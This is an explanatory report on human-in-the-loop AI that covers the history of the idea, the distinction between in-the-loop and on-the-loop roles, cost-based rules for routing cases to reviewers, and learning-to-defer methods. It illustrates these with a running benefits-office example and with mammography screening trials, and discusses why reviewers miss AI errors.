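# Human-in-the-Loop AI: How People Validate and Override AI Outputs

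## What human-in-the-loop means and where the idea came from

In human-in-the-loop AI, an AI system proposes an output and a person, the reviewer, must accept, edit or reject it before it can take effect. The output might be a diagnosis, a piece of code or a decision about somebody's money. Developers and legislators favour this arrangement as a safeguard. Engineers, lawyers and soldiers all use the phrase, but not always with the same meaning.

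Suppose a benefits office uses a model to read each application for support and recommend approval or refusal. One applicant's bank statement shows an income above the limit, and the model recommends refusal. An officer opens the file, sees that the extra income was a single late wage payment, and approves the application. The officer's decision stands, and the applicant gets the money.

Even this small case has five steps. The first is selection, in which a rule (usually called routing) sent this application to an officer, when another might have gone straight through. The second is display, which covers what the officer saw and in what order, including the recommendation, the file itself, and perhaps a score or some reasons. The third is judgement, in which the officer compares the recommendation with the evidence. The fourth is override, the decision to replace what the model proposed.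 The fifth is the return of the correction, in which the officer's approval and the reason for it go back to the people who maintain the model, so that the next late wage payment does not cause the same mistake. Any of these steps can fail while the others work. An officer with excellent judgement cannot help an applicant whose file never arrives, and the return of the correction is easy to leave out because the applicant already has the money by then.

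### Goals for people, routine work for machines

Licklider (1960) proposed the division of labour seen in the benefits office before any machine could do its share. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* described a close partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, while computers did the routine work in between. In 1957 Licklider, a psychologist, had tracked his own working hours, which he admitted was a sample of one, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For instance, he spent hours converting six sets of measurements of speech intelligibility into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

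Licklider also gave people the job of handling very improbable situations, and observed that the combined probability of such situations is often much too large to neglect. The late wage payment is one example. Each kind of oddity in a benefits file is rare, but there are so many kinds that odd files are common.

Licklider was less pleased with another kind of system already in use in 1960, which had been designed to be fully automatic but had fallen short. The people who remained in it mainly did what nobody had managed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider did not count this as symbiosis. By the same standard, a benefits officer whose only function is to supply a signature that the office could not automate would not qualify. He also expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He conceded the distant future to machines alone,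 and guessed that the interim might last 10 years or 500.

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, started from the person using the computer. His example is an architect working at a screen with a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside, keeps the lists and computes that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, while the architect designs the building. The whole system serves human purposes. Engelbart sorted its processes into those a person carries out alone, those a machine carries out alone, and those that combine the two. Above them he put an "executive capability", which plans, selects and supervises the rest. He wrote that this capability stems from habit, rules of thumb, prejudice and intuition as well as from learned method.

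Licklider and Engelbart agree that people should judge the result, though historians of the field often contrast the two. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the idea of the computer as a colleague to Licklider and the idea of the computer as a tool to Engelbart, and it describes Licklider's partnership as one of equals. That description goes too far. Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they think with a colleague, but he gave the machine a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant.

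The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a literal feedback loop. A gunner sees the gap between the gun and the target, moves a control, sees how the gap has changed and adjusts again. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history of the years from 1940 to 1985, recounts how Arnold Tustin in Britain and others in the United States modelled the human operators of tanks and aircraft with the same equations they used for the machinery, treating the person as one component of the loop. As computers became able to run the loop on their own for short periods, the person took on a higher-level role that Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, called supervisory control. The supervisor sets goals and constraints, and a remote machine pursues them with its own sensors and motors. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea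 Teleoperators*, studied supervisory control for underwater search and recovery, where the operator is on the surface and the work is on the sea bed.

Sheridan's short essay *Automation* splits supervision into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. The last four correspond fairly well to what happens in the benefits office, from judgement to the return of the correction. Planning and programming are not part of the officer's job, because other people chose the income limit and trained the model. Sheridan thought the supervisor's only remaining role might eventually be to decide what is good and what is not, which nobody he knew believed a computer could do.

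### Aviation, weapons and machine learning

Three fields then took up the language of loops, and each gave it a different sense.

In aviation, the concern was awareness. Billings (1991), in the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, described "management by consent", a way of automating a cockpit that requires the pilot to be involved and therefore to know something about what the aircraft is about to do. Billings saw automation as one of many resources available to the operator. Researchers on automation also wrote of "out-of-the-loop" performance, meaning that operators perform poorly when they have lost track of what the machine is doing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that this loop is one of information, as when somebody asks a friend to keep them in the loop. The gunner's loop was one of control, and a person can be in one loop without being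 in the other.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both on its own, but an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input or interaction. The report also counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the operator is effectively out of the loop. As Human Rights Watch (2013) noted, a Pentagon directive calls the on-the-loop kind a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and includes it in the broader category of autonomous weapon systems.

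In machine learning, the person's role is to teach the model. In active learning, for example, a model selects the cases it is least certain about, a person labels them, and the model trains on the new labels. The aim is to train an accurate model with fewer labelled examples, and no one's benefits depend on the person's answers. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) trace this approach to John McCarthy's 1959 "advice taker", a proposed program that would improve by accepting advice. They say active learning assumes that people like to work as efficient labelling machines.

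All three senses can now apply to one person, the user of an AI agent, which is a system that takes a series of actions, such as editing files or sending messages, to reach a goal. Suppose an agent asks permission to delete a folder. The user has to know enough about the agent's progress to prevent harm, as a pilot does, and has to authorise the deletion, as a weapons operator authorises a strike. The user's answer may later be used to train the model. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this convergence and defines human-in-the-loop broadly enough to cover all three senses, as people taking part by giving feedback, validating output, making decisions or labelling data. This definition accurately describes how people use the phrase, but it does not distinguish the benefits officer from someone paid to label photographs.

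### The gate and the switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the terms more sharply by asking what causes the output, rather than relying on the image of standing in or on something. They consider a person in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can effectively generate an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process generates its outputs by default, but the person can step in to prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux call the first role constitutive, comparing it to a gate, and the second corrective, comparing it to a switch.

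Whether a benefits officer is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens when the officer does nothing. If no refusal letter goes out without the officer's signature, the officer is in the loop. If letters go out at five o'clock unless the officer stops them, the officer is on the loop. The two offices could use the same screen, file and buttons, and an applicant couldn't tell them apart until an officer was absent and refusal letters were held in the first office but still sent in the second.

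An older scale of automation, which Sheridan drew up with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, has levels on both sides of this boundary. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto. On the scale, this move is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux hold that it changes the kind of role the person has. They grant that the two roles look alike during an override, because a person on the loop who steps in becomes necessary to that outcome. The roles differ in all the other outcomes, which occur without human involvement.

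One person can hold different roles in different parts of the same system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. An office might hold every refusal until an officer signs it, but send approvals without a signature and give officers a day to recall them. The officers would then be in the loop for refusals and on the loop for approvals, so the claim that the office "has a human in the loop" would be true only of refusals.

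People on the loop may watch decisions as the system makes them, review them periodically, or set limits in advance on what the system may do. A weekly audit is a periodic review, so it can improve next week's decisions but happens after last week's have taken effect. If the office holds its letters until the audit is over, however, Baum and Laux class the audit as a slower form of live monitoring.

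None of this guarantees that the person thinks about the decision. An officer who clicks "approve" on whatever appears is still a gate, since nothing happens without the click. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) adopt the taxonomy in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* and conclude that a gate provides no oversight when people approve outputs as a matter of routine. Baum and Laux go further and reserve oversight proper for someone on the loop, who stands outside the process and has the preparation and means to intervene. This is surprising because legal discussion often equates oversight with presence in the decision chain. It also seems to exclude the conscientious officer who reads every file and surely does oversee the model. Baum and Laux reply that one person may fill both roles, but that the roles then conflict because the officer is both a working part of the process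 and its critic. That conflict is real, although this use of "oversight" departs somewhat from ordinary speech to keep the taxonomy consistent.

Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. A judge who weighs a risk score against the rest of the case could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay could not, and so has less to check the overlay against.

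### A dispute over the name

Natarajan and colleagues instead distinguish "human-in-the-loop" from "AI-in-the-loop" systems by who is in control. In one of their two opening examples, an AI system recommends videos and people correct it when it shows something inappropriate. The system takes the corrections into account and decides what to show. In the other, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and an AI system warns that the patient has diabetes. The physician may reply that the acute pain must come first, or may change the prescription. They would call the recommender "human-in-the-loop" because the AI drives it, and the physician's system "AI-in-the-loop" because the physician was treating patients before the AI arrived and could continue without it.

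These examples get different labels under Baum and Laux's test. Videos appear by default and people only correct the selection, so the people are on the loop. The physician is in the loop because no prescription exists until the physician writes it. The two groups, working two years apart, define the term so differently that one group's clearest case of a human in the loop is something else under the other's definition.

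Natarajan and colleagues distinguish systems that the AI drives from those that a person drives because the two need to be evaluated differently. Designers can judge an AI-driven system largely by its accuracy. When a person drives, test-set accuracy is a poor guide, and designers need to measure the AI's effect on the whole activity, such as the health of a physician's patients. The dangers also differ. An AI-driven system may get bad advice from the human, whereas a person who drives may misread the AI's output. Natarajan and colleagues also accept that one kind of system can contain the other. Detecting drug interactions is defined well enough to automate, but it is part of medical diagnosis, which is not.

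The benefits office is hard to classify. It handled applications long before it had a model, which points to AI-in-the-loop, but officers now respond to a recommendation the model has already made. Who is in control depends on how often and how freely officers depart from that recommendation, which an organisation chart can't show.

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the phrase "human in the loop" for most of the systems it now describes. They argue that a loop needs a path that returns to where it began. Sheridan's remote vehicles had such a path, because information flowed from the sensors to the controller and instructions flowed back to the motors. A deployed decision system draws information from many sources and issues a decision, but does not routinely send anything back to those sources. Pointing to a human in the loop of such a system suggests a control that nobody has shown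 to exist. They call this practice "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and advise readers who meet the phrase to ask whether it refers to training or to decisions, what effect the human is supposed to have, and whether there is any evidence of that effect. They are also dissatisfied with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's proposal to put computers in the loop and people at the centre, because it still describes the system as a loop.

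They allow one exception, for systems that keep learning from people's corrections, but consider these far from being deployed where the stakes are high, and note that learning loops are not meant to provide oversight. The point about oversight is sound, but the one about deployment is hard to reconcile with Mitchell and colleagues' report that users' responses to AI agents can feed further training. It is better to check whether corrections feed back into each system. In the study by Faas and colleagues, eight university tutors spent three months reviewing conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The lecturer used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once, in order to check its quality before it affected students. The tutors doubted that their corrections mattered, even after the researchers redesigned the interface. For most of that term,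 Wilson and colleagues' description would have fitted exactly, even though the tutors' corrections could be used to update the assistant.

From here on, this report uses "human-in-the-loop" as Baum and Laux do, to mean that a person must make a decision before an AI output takes effect, whether or not any correction is fed back to the AI. "Human-on-the-loop" means that the AI acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. "AI-in-the-loop" means that the person does the task and the AI assists or comments. For example, a physician who signs a prescription drafted by the system is in the loop, but if the physician writes the prescription and the system issues a warning, the AI is in the loop. None of the three terms implies that the person pays attention.

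### What the arrangement promises

The most common reason for putting a person in the loop is to reduce errors. The reviewer and the model make different mistakes, so one should catch what the other misses. This works only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

People also hope that the reviewer will supply context the model lacks. The officer knows that employers sometimes pay late, or can telephone and ask, whereas the model has only the figures. This is Licklider's argument about improbable situations, and it has become stronger with the arrival of agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers cannot test an agent in advance against every sequence of actions it might take, so somebody has to judge some of those actions as they happen.

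People also want someone to answer for the decision. An applicant who loses an income can ask an officer why, and expect an explanation and perhaps a reversal. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems partly for this reason. But Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer can end up responsible for outcomes they had no effective way to influence.

Some of these aims require more than others. The office only has to add a button to put a name on every refusal, but to catch the late wage payment it needs an officer with time to open the file, enough knowledge to see what the payment was, and the authority to disagree with the model.

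## How a system decides which outputs a person checks

The officer who noticed the late wage payment saw the file only because a routing rule had sent it for review. An office can write such a rule in four main ways. It can send officers every application. It can send them a random sample, perhaps one file in ten. It can send only the files on which the model reports low confidence and let the other recommendations take effect. Or it can learn the rule from records of which past cases the model got wrong and which ones officers got wrong. An AI agent that asks permission to delete a folder, but not to open one, also follows a routing rule.

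Unless the office sends every application to an officer, some have no person in the loop. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, contrasts two arrangements. In human oversight, a person reviews the machine's output, as the benefits officer does. In "learning to abstain", an orchestrator gives each case to either the machine or a person, and whichever receives it decides alone. The survey's example of learning to abstain is an online forum with far too many messages for its moderators to read. Most of the mathematics of routing assumes that the person decides alone. A benefits officer sees the model's recommendation first, so the mathematics applies to the office only if the officer's error rate includes the effect of seeing it.

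### Chow's rule, with a reviewer who makes mistakes

The low-confidence rule comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that reads printed characters may do better to reject a smudged one than to guess. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for rejecting cases and related the error rate to the share of cases rejected. Suppose that a wrong answer carries a penalty of c, a rejection carries a penalty of r and a right answer carries none. If an answer has a probability p of being wrong, the average penalty for using it is pc. The machine should therefore reject the case when pc is greater than r, which is when p is greater than r/c. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of later work, adds the condition that r must be less than c, because otherwise the machine would do better to answer every time.

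Chow's rule stops at the rejection. The office can't stop there, because somebody still has to decide the application, and that person may be wrong too. Let e be the reviewer's error rate. Referring a case now costs r for the review and, on average, ec for the reviewer's mistakes. The office should refer a case when pc is greater than r + ec, and dividing by c gives the rule:

p > e + r/c

A case is worth reviewing only if the model's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's, e, by more than r/c, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong decision. As wrong decisions become more costly, r/c shrinks towards zero but e doesn't change. High stakes can therefore justify spending more on review, but they never justify, on grounds of accuracy, sending a case to a reviewer who is more likely than the model to get it wrong.

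Suppose an office has 1,000 applications to decide. A wrong decision costs $1,000, a review costs $20 and officers are wrong 5 per cent of the time, so the threshold for referring a file to an officer is a model error rate of 0.05 + 20/1,000, or 0.07. The model has a 1 per cent chance of error on 900 of the applications and a 30 per cent chance on the other 100. With no review, the office can expect nine wrong decisions among the 900 and 30 among the 100, which cost $39,000. If officers decide every application, the office can expect to pay $20,000 for reviews and $50,000 for the officers' 50 mistakes, or $70,000. If it refers only the 100 doubtful files, the expected total is $16,000: $9,000 for the model's nine mistakes, $2,000 for reviews and $5,000 for the officers' five mistakes.

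Full review is the worst option, partly because it takes officers' time and partly because officers make more mistakes than the model on the 900 easy files. They err 5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for the model, so full review raises the number of mistakes on those files from nine to 45. Even if the officers' time were free, full review would cost the office $50,000.

A random sample also does badly. The average file costs $70 to review and $39 to leave alone, so checking 100 files at random costs $3,100 more than reviewing none. But random checks have a different use when the assumptions behind the $16,000 fail. The table gives the expected cost in that case and in two others.

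| | No review | Full review | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as assumed | $39,000 | $70,000 | $16,000 |
| Model wrong on 10% of the 900 "easy" files | $120,000 | $70,000 | $97,000 |
| Officers wrong on 30% of the 100 doubtful files, but on 5% overall | $39,000 | $70,000 | $41,000 |

### Errors that the model is sure about

Routing by confidence requires calibration, the match between the confidence a model assigns to its outputs and how often they are right. Suppose a large employer changes its payroll system and begins to pay late. The model still assigns a 1 per cent chance of error to the 900 files, but it is now wrong on 10 per cent of them. Routing then costs $97,000, which is $27,000 more than full review. The officers could not detect the change from the files they review, because they see only the other 100. The two policies cost the same when the true error rate on the unseen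 files equals the threshold of 7 per cent.

Engineers have long known about this weakness. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer and reports better results on remote-sensing images. An office could likewise set separate thresholds for refusals and approvals, which would help if the model were overconfident mainly about refusals.

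Calibration does not have to be perfect, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. If the cost of rejection is 0.2 and there are two possible answers, a machine can give an answer whose probability is known to be above 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the exact figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Similarly, the office loses nothing if the model reports a 1 per cent chance of error for files on which it errs 4 per cent of the time, because both figures are below the 7 per cent threshold. It loses money when the model reports a figure below 7 per cent for a file whose true chance of error is above it.

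Random checks can detect when a model understates its error rate. If an office checks 50 randomly chosen confident recommendations each month, it should find about one mistake every two months when the model's stated error rate of 1 per cent is accurate, and about five a month when the true rate is 10 per cent. The checkers need to be more careful than ordinary reviewers, because officers who are wrong 5 per cent of the time would report two or three false alarms a month.

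Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some errors with high confidence. In the $16,000 case, the office still makes 14 wrong decisions, nine on files that no officer opens. If the model's confidence had been 99 per cent for the applicant with the late wage payment, the office would have sent the refusal without an officer checking it.

### Learning when to hand over

Review can also fail because officers make more mistakes on the doubtful files than on others. Officers who are wrong 5 per cent of the time make 50 mistakes in 1,000 files. Suppose that 30 of those mistakes fall among the 100 doubtful files, because the documents that mislead the model also mislead officers. The office then pays $2,000 for reviews and ends up with as many wrong decisions as it would have had without them, although its records still show an average officer error rate of 5 per cent.

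Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give a medical example. A model for detecting melanoma performs badly on a form of the cancer that lacks pigment, and so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues called their remedy "learning to defer". It trains the model to reduce the losses of the whole system, which for each case are

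(1 − s) × the model's loss + s × the reviewer's loss

where s is 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it does not. Older methods of learning to reject put a fixed penalty in place of the reviewer's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the reviewer has the same loss on every case, which real reviewers do not. The approach also bears on fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases.

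Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when every wrong decision counts equally, the best policy is to refer a case if the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Adding a charge for review gives the office's rule again, with e now the reviewer's error rate on that kind of case. Officers who are wrong on 30 per cent of the doubtful files would get none of them, since the model's 0.30 chance of error is less than 0.30 + 0.02.

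Computers cannot easily minimise the number of wrong decisions directly, so Mozannar and Sontag derived a substitute that is easier to minimise. They add a "defer" output to the model's ordinary answers. During training, each past case strengthens the output for the correct answer, and also strengthens "defer" if the reviewer got that case right. They prove that the best solution to the substitute problem makes the same decisions as the best policy for the original one.

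Training a model together with the rule that refers cases to a reviewer can work better than training the model separately. The separate method is simpler: train the model in the ordinary way, estimate how often the reviewer is right, and refer each case to whichever has the higher score. Mozannar and Sontag show how it can fail, using an example with two groups of cases, a reviewer who is perfect on the larger group, and a model that can only draw one straight line between the possible answers. Training the model on all the cases fits the line to both groups at once, so it probably fits neither well. Joint training can leave the larger group to the reviewer and fit the line to the smaller one. The advantage should be greatest when the model is simple or data are scarce.

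All these methods need past cases with records of the model's answer, the reviewer's answer and the right answer. A benefits office often does not know the right answer. It may learn of a wrong refusal if the applicant appeals, but many people do not appeal, and the office would count unappealed refusals as correct.

### Reviewers who get tired

The early work also treated the reviewer's error rate as fixed over time. Several papers from 2026 drop that assumption. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer who improves during the first few cases and then declines as the work accumulates. They mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 was typical. Each referral uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the system has to choose between referring a case now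 and saving that attention for a harder one that may arrive later. Zhang and colleagues let the designer set lower and upper limits on the reviewer's share of the work, and train the system to be as accurate as possible within them. On four image datasets, their system was more accurate than earlier methods that gave the reviewer the same amount of work. The reviewers were simulated, and the simulation assumed that they recovered completely between sessions but not at all within one.

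*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a method that decides which cases to refer using the reviewer's recent record, without assuming a particular pattern of fatigue. The paper cites a study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancer-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. The method receives the outcomes of the cases it has referred and uses them to adjust its next decision. In an image-sorting task with a simulated reviewer, based on a real person whose accuracy fell sharply late in the session, the method raised the whole system's accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 per cent. The gain was about the same when Mou and colleagues replayed that person's actual answers.

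Most of this gain came from the typical pattern of a session, which the system had learned in training. Withholding all feedback on the reviewer's performance reduced the gain by at most 0.36 percentage points. An office might therefore get much of the benefit just by knowing that its officers tire after lunch. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets feedback only on the cases it refers. If it stops referring cases to a tired officer, it can't detect when the officer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasional referrals to find out, which amounts to checking the reviewer at random. They also warn that employers could use records of reviewers' performance to monitor individual workers, and that a system that takes cases away from people it rates as unreliable reduces oversight if the system itself is wrong.

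*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's own predictions get worse when it also has to learn which of several experts to trust. This happens even though a larger pool of reviewers can bring wider knowledge, with some officers knowing about self-employment and others about disability. With a single expert, the predictions get worse only under particular conditions, but the difficulty is inherent in the problem when there are several. The proposed remedy selects, for each training case, one expert who was right and in whom the model has confidence, which makes the task more like learning to work with a single reviewer.

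*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to numerical predictions, where consulting an expert is worthwhile if the expected reduction in error is worth more than the fee. The system doesn't have to adopt the expert's answer and instead learns to correct it. This may well improve accuracy, but it also means the system decides the final answer, so the expert is no longer a reviewer.

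### Choosing cases to teach the model

Active learning also sends uncertain cases to people, but to improve the model. Natarajan and colleagues note that it usually treats the person as an oracle, a source of correct labels, which in the office's formula would mean setting e to zero. Suppose that 40 applicants work for the same employer and all received their wages late. The model might learn the pattern from labels for five of them, and active learning would then have little reason to request labels for the other 35. A routing rule that protects decisions has to send all 40 applications to an officer, because each one determines somebody's income. An application that the office settled last year might also be very useful for training the model, although there is no decision left to protect.

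An office can use its officers' corrections for both purposes, but the corrections from a confidence rule are an unbalanced set of training examples. They include many files on which the model had low confidence and none on which it was wrong with high confidence.

### Routing in breast screening

The largest tests of routing with real patients come from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Most mammograms show no cancer, and many countries are short of radiologists.

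The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading with AI support. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the AI group, a system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the score determined only whether a second one did. The radiologists also saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas of the image.

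In an interim analysis of 39,996 women in the AI group, radiologists found 208 of the 244 cancers among the 2,875 women who scored 10. They found six among the 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7, or about one for every 5,000 examinations. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour, so each of those six cancers took about 100 hours of reading to find. The trial kept these readings, but anyone who proposes to drop them has to compare that time with the harm of a missed cancer, the same comparison as between r and c in the office.

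*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in the full trial found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. With AI support, they did 44.2 per cent fewer readings (61,248 instead of 109,692), and the rate of false alarms barely differed.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with AI and 1.76 in the group screened without it. The ratio was 0.88 (95 per cent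 confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers in return for the saving in work, and the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. The trial therefore shows that the saving was safe by this standard, but it leaves open whether AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer.

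Routing alone can hardly explain the extra cancers detected, since it removed a reader from most examinations. Radiologists more likely found them because of the marks and because they knew a case had scored 10. Lång and colleagues intended the score to have this effect, expecting it to make radiologists more alert on high-risk examinations and less inclined to raise false alarms on the others. The trial tested the routing, scores and marks together, with mostly experienced radiologists at one reading centre, so it can't show what the routing rule would do alone.

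The score is also much better at identifying cancers that radiologists find than those they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on past Norwegian screening examinations. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5 per cent. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0 and 44.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader with either version. Not all of these are errors, because some interval cancers are not visible at screening. But the result resembles the office's third case, in which the model and the reviewer fail on the same files.

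The AI system in the German PRAIM study used two thresholds. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the system. The system tagged 56.7 per cent of examinations as "normal". It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 per cent it rated most suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area and the radiologist had to look again. The developers had set both thresholds on separate data representative of German screening, aiming for 60 and 1.5 per cent.

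The safety net prompts radiologists to recheck only a small share of examinations. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and changed their assessment 1,077 times, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. Overall, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI support raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, with slightly fewer women called back for further tests. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because the examinations were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists used the AI system for examinations tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, so over half of the estimated difference comes from adjusting for this habit.

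Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged normal. The number of readings would have fallen by 56.7 per cent, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI. However, 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal would have been missed.

Twenty is a minimum because it excludes any cancer that the system tagged normal and the radiologists also missed. The comparison group gives some idea of how many may have been missed. The system had also classified those examinations, without showing the result, and radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 it had classified as normal, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but radiologists also spent less time on the tagged examinations,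 a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Some radiologists may have looked less carefully because they had already seen the normal tag.

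## How people judge AI outputs, and why they miss errors

In the German screening study, radiologists spent about half as long on mammograms tagged "normal" as on those with neither a tag nor an alert. This usually does no harm, because almost none of the women whose scans are tagged "normal" have cancer. But a reviewer who looks only briefly at cases the system has passed will eventually miss one of its errors. Benefits officers are also tempted to review such cases too quickly.

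Suppose an officer opens the file with the late wage payment. The screen shows the word "refuse" above the applicant's income and a link to the bank statement. The model was right about the last 40 files, and this one looks no different. The officer can agree with one click, but to disagree, they have to open the statement, notice the late payment, work out why it was late, perhaps telephone the employer, and write down a reason.

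The officer can go wrong in several ways. Anchoring keeps people close to an answer they have already seen, so an officer who starts from "refuse" may read the statement for reasons to refuse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Officers can also lose vigilance after finding no errors, going from checking every statement at nine o'clock to checking hardly any by noon. The office's records look the same in each case because they show only that the officer agreed with the model, but the remedies differ. Hiding the recommendation until the officer has answered should reduce anchoring, but an officer who trusts the model more than their own reading can still switch to the recommendation once it appears.

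The effort needed to check an AI output depends on what the system displays. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that a radiologist can check a spot marked by software on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the idea. Similarly, "refuse: income above the limit in March" is easier for an officer to check than "refuse", because the officer knows which line of the statement to read.

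When an AI fails to mark a problem, the reviewer has no mark to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service reviewed 60 screening examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time with AI, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors.

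### Watching for errors that hardly ever come

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people make poor monitors of good machines. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where computers ran the process and an operator stood by in case something went wrong. Designers who thought people were unreliable had automated whatever they could and left operators an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, much as Licklider had complained in 1960. One of those tasks was to monitor the automation.

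Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments, published by Norman Mackworth in 1950, which indicated that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm to catch unlikely faults, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Office staff who must type a reason for every decision may likewise enter the same sentence each time.

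Even a fully attentive operator will have difficulty checking decisions that a company gave to a computer because the computer makes them better. The operator cannot repeat the computer's work as fast, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that if the company automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate, the human monitor has "an impossible task".

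A benefits officer is better placed than the plant operator in some respects. A file does not change while the officer reads it, and the officer may know things about employers that the model does not. Opening files is also more active than watching a dial, so the half-hour limit may not apply. But errors are rare in both jobs. If the model is wrong on 1 per cent of the easy files, an officer who reviews 25 of them a day will see one error every four working days on average.

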